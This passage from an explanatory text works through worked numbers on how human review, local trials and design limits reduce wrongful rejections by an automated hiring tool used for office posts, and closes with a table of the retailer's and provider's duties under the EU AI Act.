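Suppose 1,200 people apply for the office posts and 300 of them are qualified. The tool shortlists 300 people and rejects the other 900. In the warehouse setting it wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, which would be 30 out of 300. For office posts the rate is 18%, or 54 people, but nobody at the retailer knows this.

Using the tool for office jobs therefore adds 24 wrong rejections before anyone reviews a file. The retailer could avoid them by using the tool only for warehouse jobs, provided that its other method for choosing office staff wrongly rejected no more than 10%.

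A recruiter has 12 hours to check rejections and spends three minutes on each file, which is enough time to check 240 of the 900, picked at random. About 14 of the 54 wrong rejections will be among them. The recruiter corrects half of these, about 7, which leaves about 47 qualified people rejected.

The calculation as a formula is:

Errors left = E × (1 − s × c)

After the recruiter's checks, E × (1 − s × c) wrong rejections remain, where E is the initial number of wrong rejections, s is the share of rejected files that the recruiter checks, and c is the share of errors seen that the recruiter corrects. Here, 54 × (1 − 0.267 × 0.5) is about 47. In the warehouse setting, the same 12 hours would reduce 30 errors to 26.

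The 12 hours of review thus make up for less than a third of the 24 additional errors. Even an experienced recruiter might correct only half of the errors under review, because the recruiter knows that the tool has already rejected these people. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants often followed biased recommendations.

The review also does little to alert the retailer to the problem. The recruiter finds about 7 errors, compared with 4 in a warehouse round of the same size, and chance could easily produce such a difference. If the retailer scales up the 7 errors to all 900 rejections, it estimates 27 errors, half the true number, because the recruiter overlooked half the errors in the sample.

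The shortlist would be a better warning sign. It has as many places as there are qualified applicants, so each qualified person the tool rejects leaves a place for someone unqualified. Interviewers would find 54 unqualified people among the 300, compared with 30 in the warehouse setting. Real numbers are rarely this neat, and a weak shortlist can also mean that few good people applied, but a rise from 10% to 18% is a good reason to examine the rejections more closely.

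Nobody reads the other 660 rejected files. Those applicants have probably received a decision based solely on automated processing, which data protection law restricts. Reviewing a sample may be a sensible way to monitor the tool, but it doesn't give each applicant a human decision.

### Changing one assumption in each layer

More review time strengthens control in use. With 24 hours, the recruiter can check 480 files and correct about 14 errors, leaving 40. Checking all 900 files takes 45 hours and leaves 27 errors, because the recruiter still misses half of them. In the warehouse setting, 26 errors remain after 12 hours of review. One type of control can sometimes compensate for another, but on these numbers even a complete review doesn't quite make up for using the software outside the setting it was tested in.

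Reading faster may not help. At 90 seconds a file, the recruiter could check 480 files in 12 hours. But if the recruiter then corrected only a quarter of the errors seen, they would still make about 7 corrections. An auditor should therefore ask how many planted errors recruiters catch, as well as how many files they read.

A local trial before use strengthens control by context if the retailer acts on the result. Suppose the retailer still has 800 old office applications that it may lawfully use, and its recruiters judged 200 of these applicants qualified at the time. It runs all 800 through the tool, which rejects 600, and counts the qualified applicants among those rejected. It should expect about 20 if the tool works as well as it did for warehouse jobs, and about 36 if the tool rejects 18% of qualified office applicants. If the retailer treats 28 or more as a failure, it will reach the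 wrong conclusion roughly one time in 20 in either case. With only 50 qualified applicants, the expected numbers are 5 and 9, and even with a sensible threshold it would be wrong about one time in five.

The recruiters who judged the old applications may have overlooked good people, in which case the trial partly measures whether the tool agrees with those recruiters. Having a second recruiter reread some of the old rejections would help.

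Suppose the trial shows that the tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified bookkeepers and 30% of qualified customer service staff. Of the 1,200 new applicants, 800 want bookkeeping jobs and 400 want customer service jobs, and a quarter of each group is qualified. The tool would wrongly reject 24 qualified bookkeepers and 30 qualified customer service applicants. The retailer keeps the tool for bookkeeping and has a recruiter read all 400 customer service applications without it, which takes 20 hours. If the recruiter misses 10% of the qualified applicants, 34 qualified people are wrongly rejected across both groups (24 + 10). If the recruiter spent the same 20 hours randomly checking the tool's rejections instead, 42 would be wrongly rejected.

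Restricting the types of job the tool can handle strengthens control by design. If the tool doesn't rank applicants for office posts, it can't wrongly reject any of them, but recruiters have to read all 1,200 applications, which takes 60 hours. At the same 10% miss rate, they would overlook 30 qualified people.

| Arrangement for 1,200 applicants | Recruiter hours | Qualified people still rejected |
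|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs, 240 random checks | 12 | 26 |
| Office posts, no review | 0 | 54 |
| Office posts, 240 random checks | 12 | 47 |
| Office posts, 480 random checks | 24 | 40 |
| Office posts, all 900 rejections checked | 45 | 27 |
| Local trial, then the tool for bookkeeping only | 20, plus the trial | 34 |
| Design limit, all applications read by recruiters | 60 | 30 |

On these assumptions, the design limit takes more time than a full review of the tool's rejections and leaves slightly more errors. But it works even if nobody at the retailer notices that the setting has changed, while every other improvement in the table requires someone to suspect a problem and pay for the extra hours. The limit would make things worse if the retailer kept to 12 hours, because recruiters could then read only 240 of the 1,200 applications, and nobody would read the applications of about 240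 qualified people.

The comparison depends heavily on the 10% miss rate. If recruiters working alone missed 20% of qualified applicants, the design limit would leave 60 errors, more than the tool makes without review. The retailer could estimate its own rate by having two recruiters independently read the same 100 applications.

### Which steps the law requires

| Step | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
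| Test on representative applicants and state the accuracy in the manual | Required of the provider |
| Make the tool refuse office applications | Not expressly required, though Article 9(5) may demand it if the provider knows of the risk |
| Keep the tool to warehouse jobs | Required of the retailer only if the instructions set this limit |
| Try the tool on old office applications | Voluntary, unless the instructions require it |
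| Put a competent and properly supported recruiter in charge | Required of the retailer |
| Check 240 rejected files | Depends on the instructions, since the Act sets no number |
| Check more files than the instructions require | Mostly voluntary, though the recruiter must have the "necessary" support |
| Tell applicants that the retailer uses the tool on them | Required of the retailer |
| Suspend the tool if there is reason to think it presents a risk | Required of the retailer |

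A trial is voluntary unless the manual requires one, and the retailer has a reason to avoid it. If the retailer runs a trial and finds that the tool wrongly rejected 36 of 200 qualified people, it may have reason to think that the tool presents a risk, and would then have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. The case for suspension would be especially strong if the errors fell mainly on women or older applicants. A retailer that never runs the trial may not learn enough for the duty to apply.
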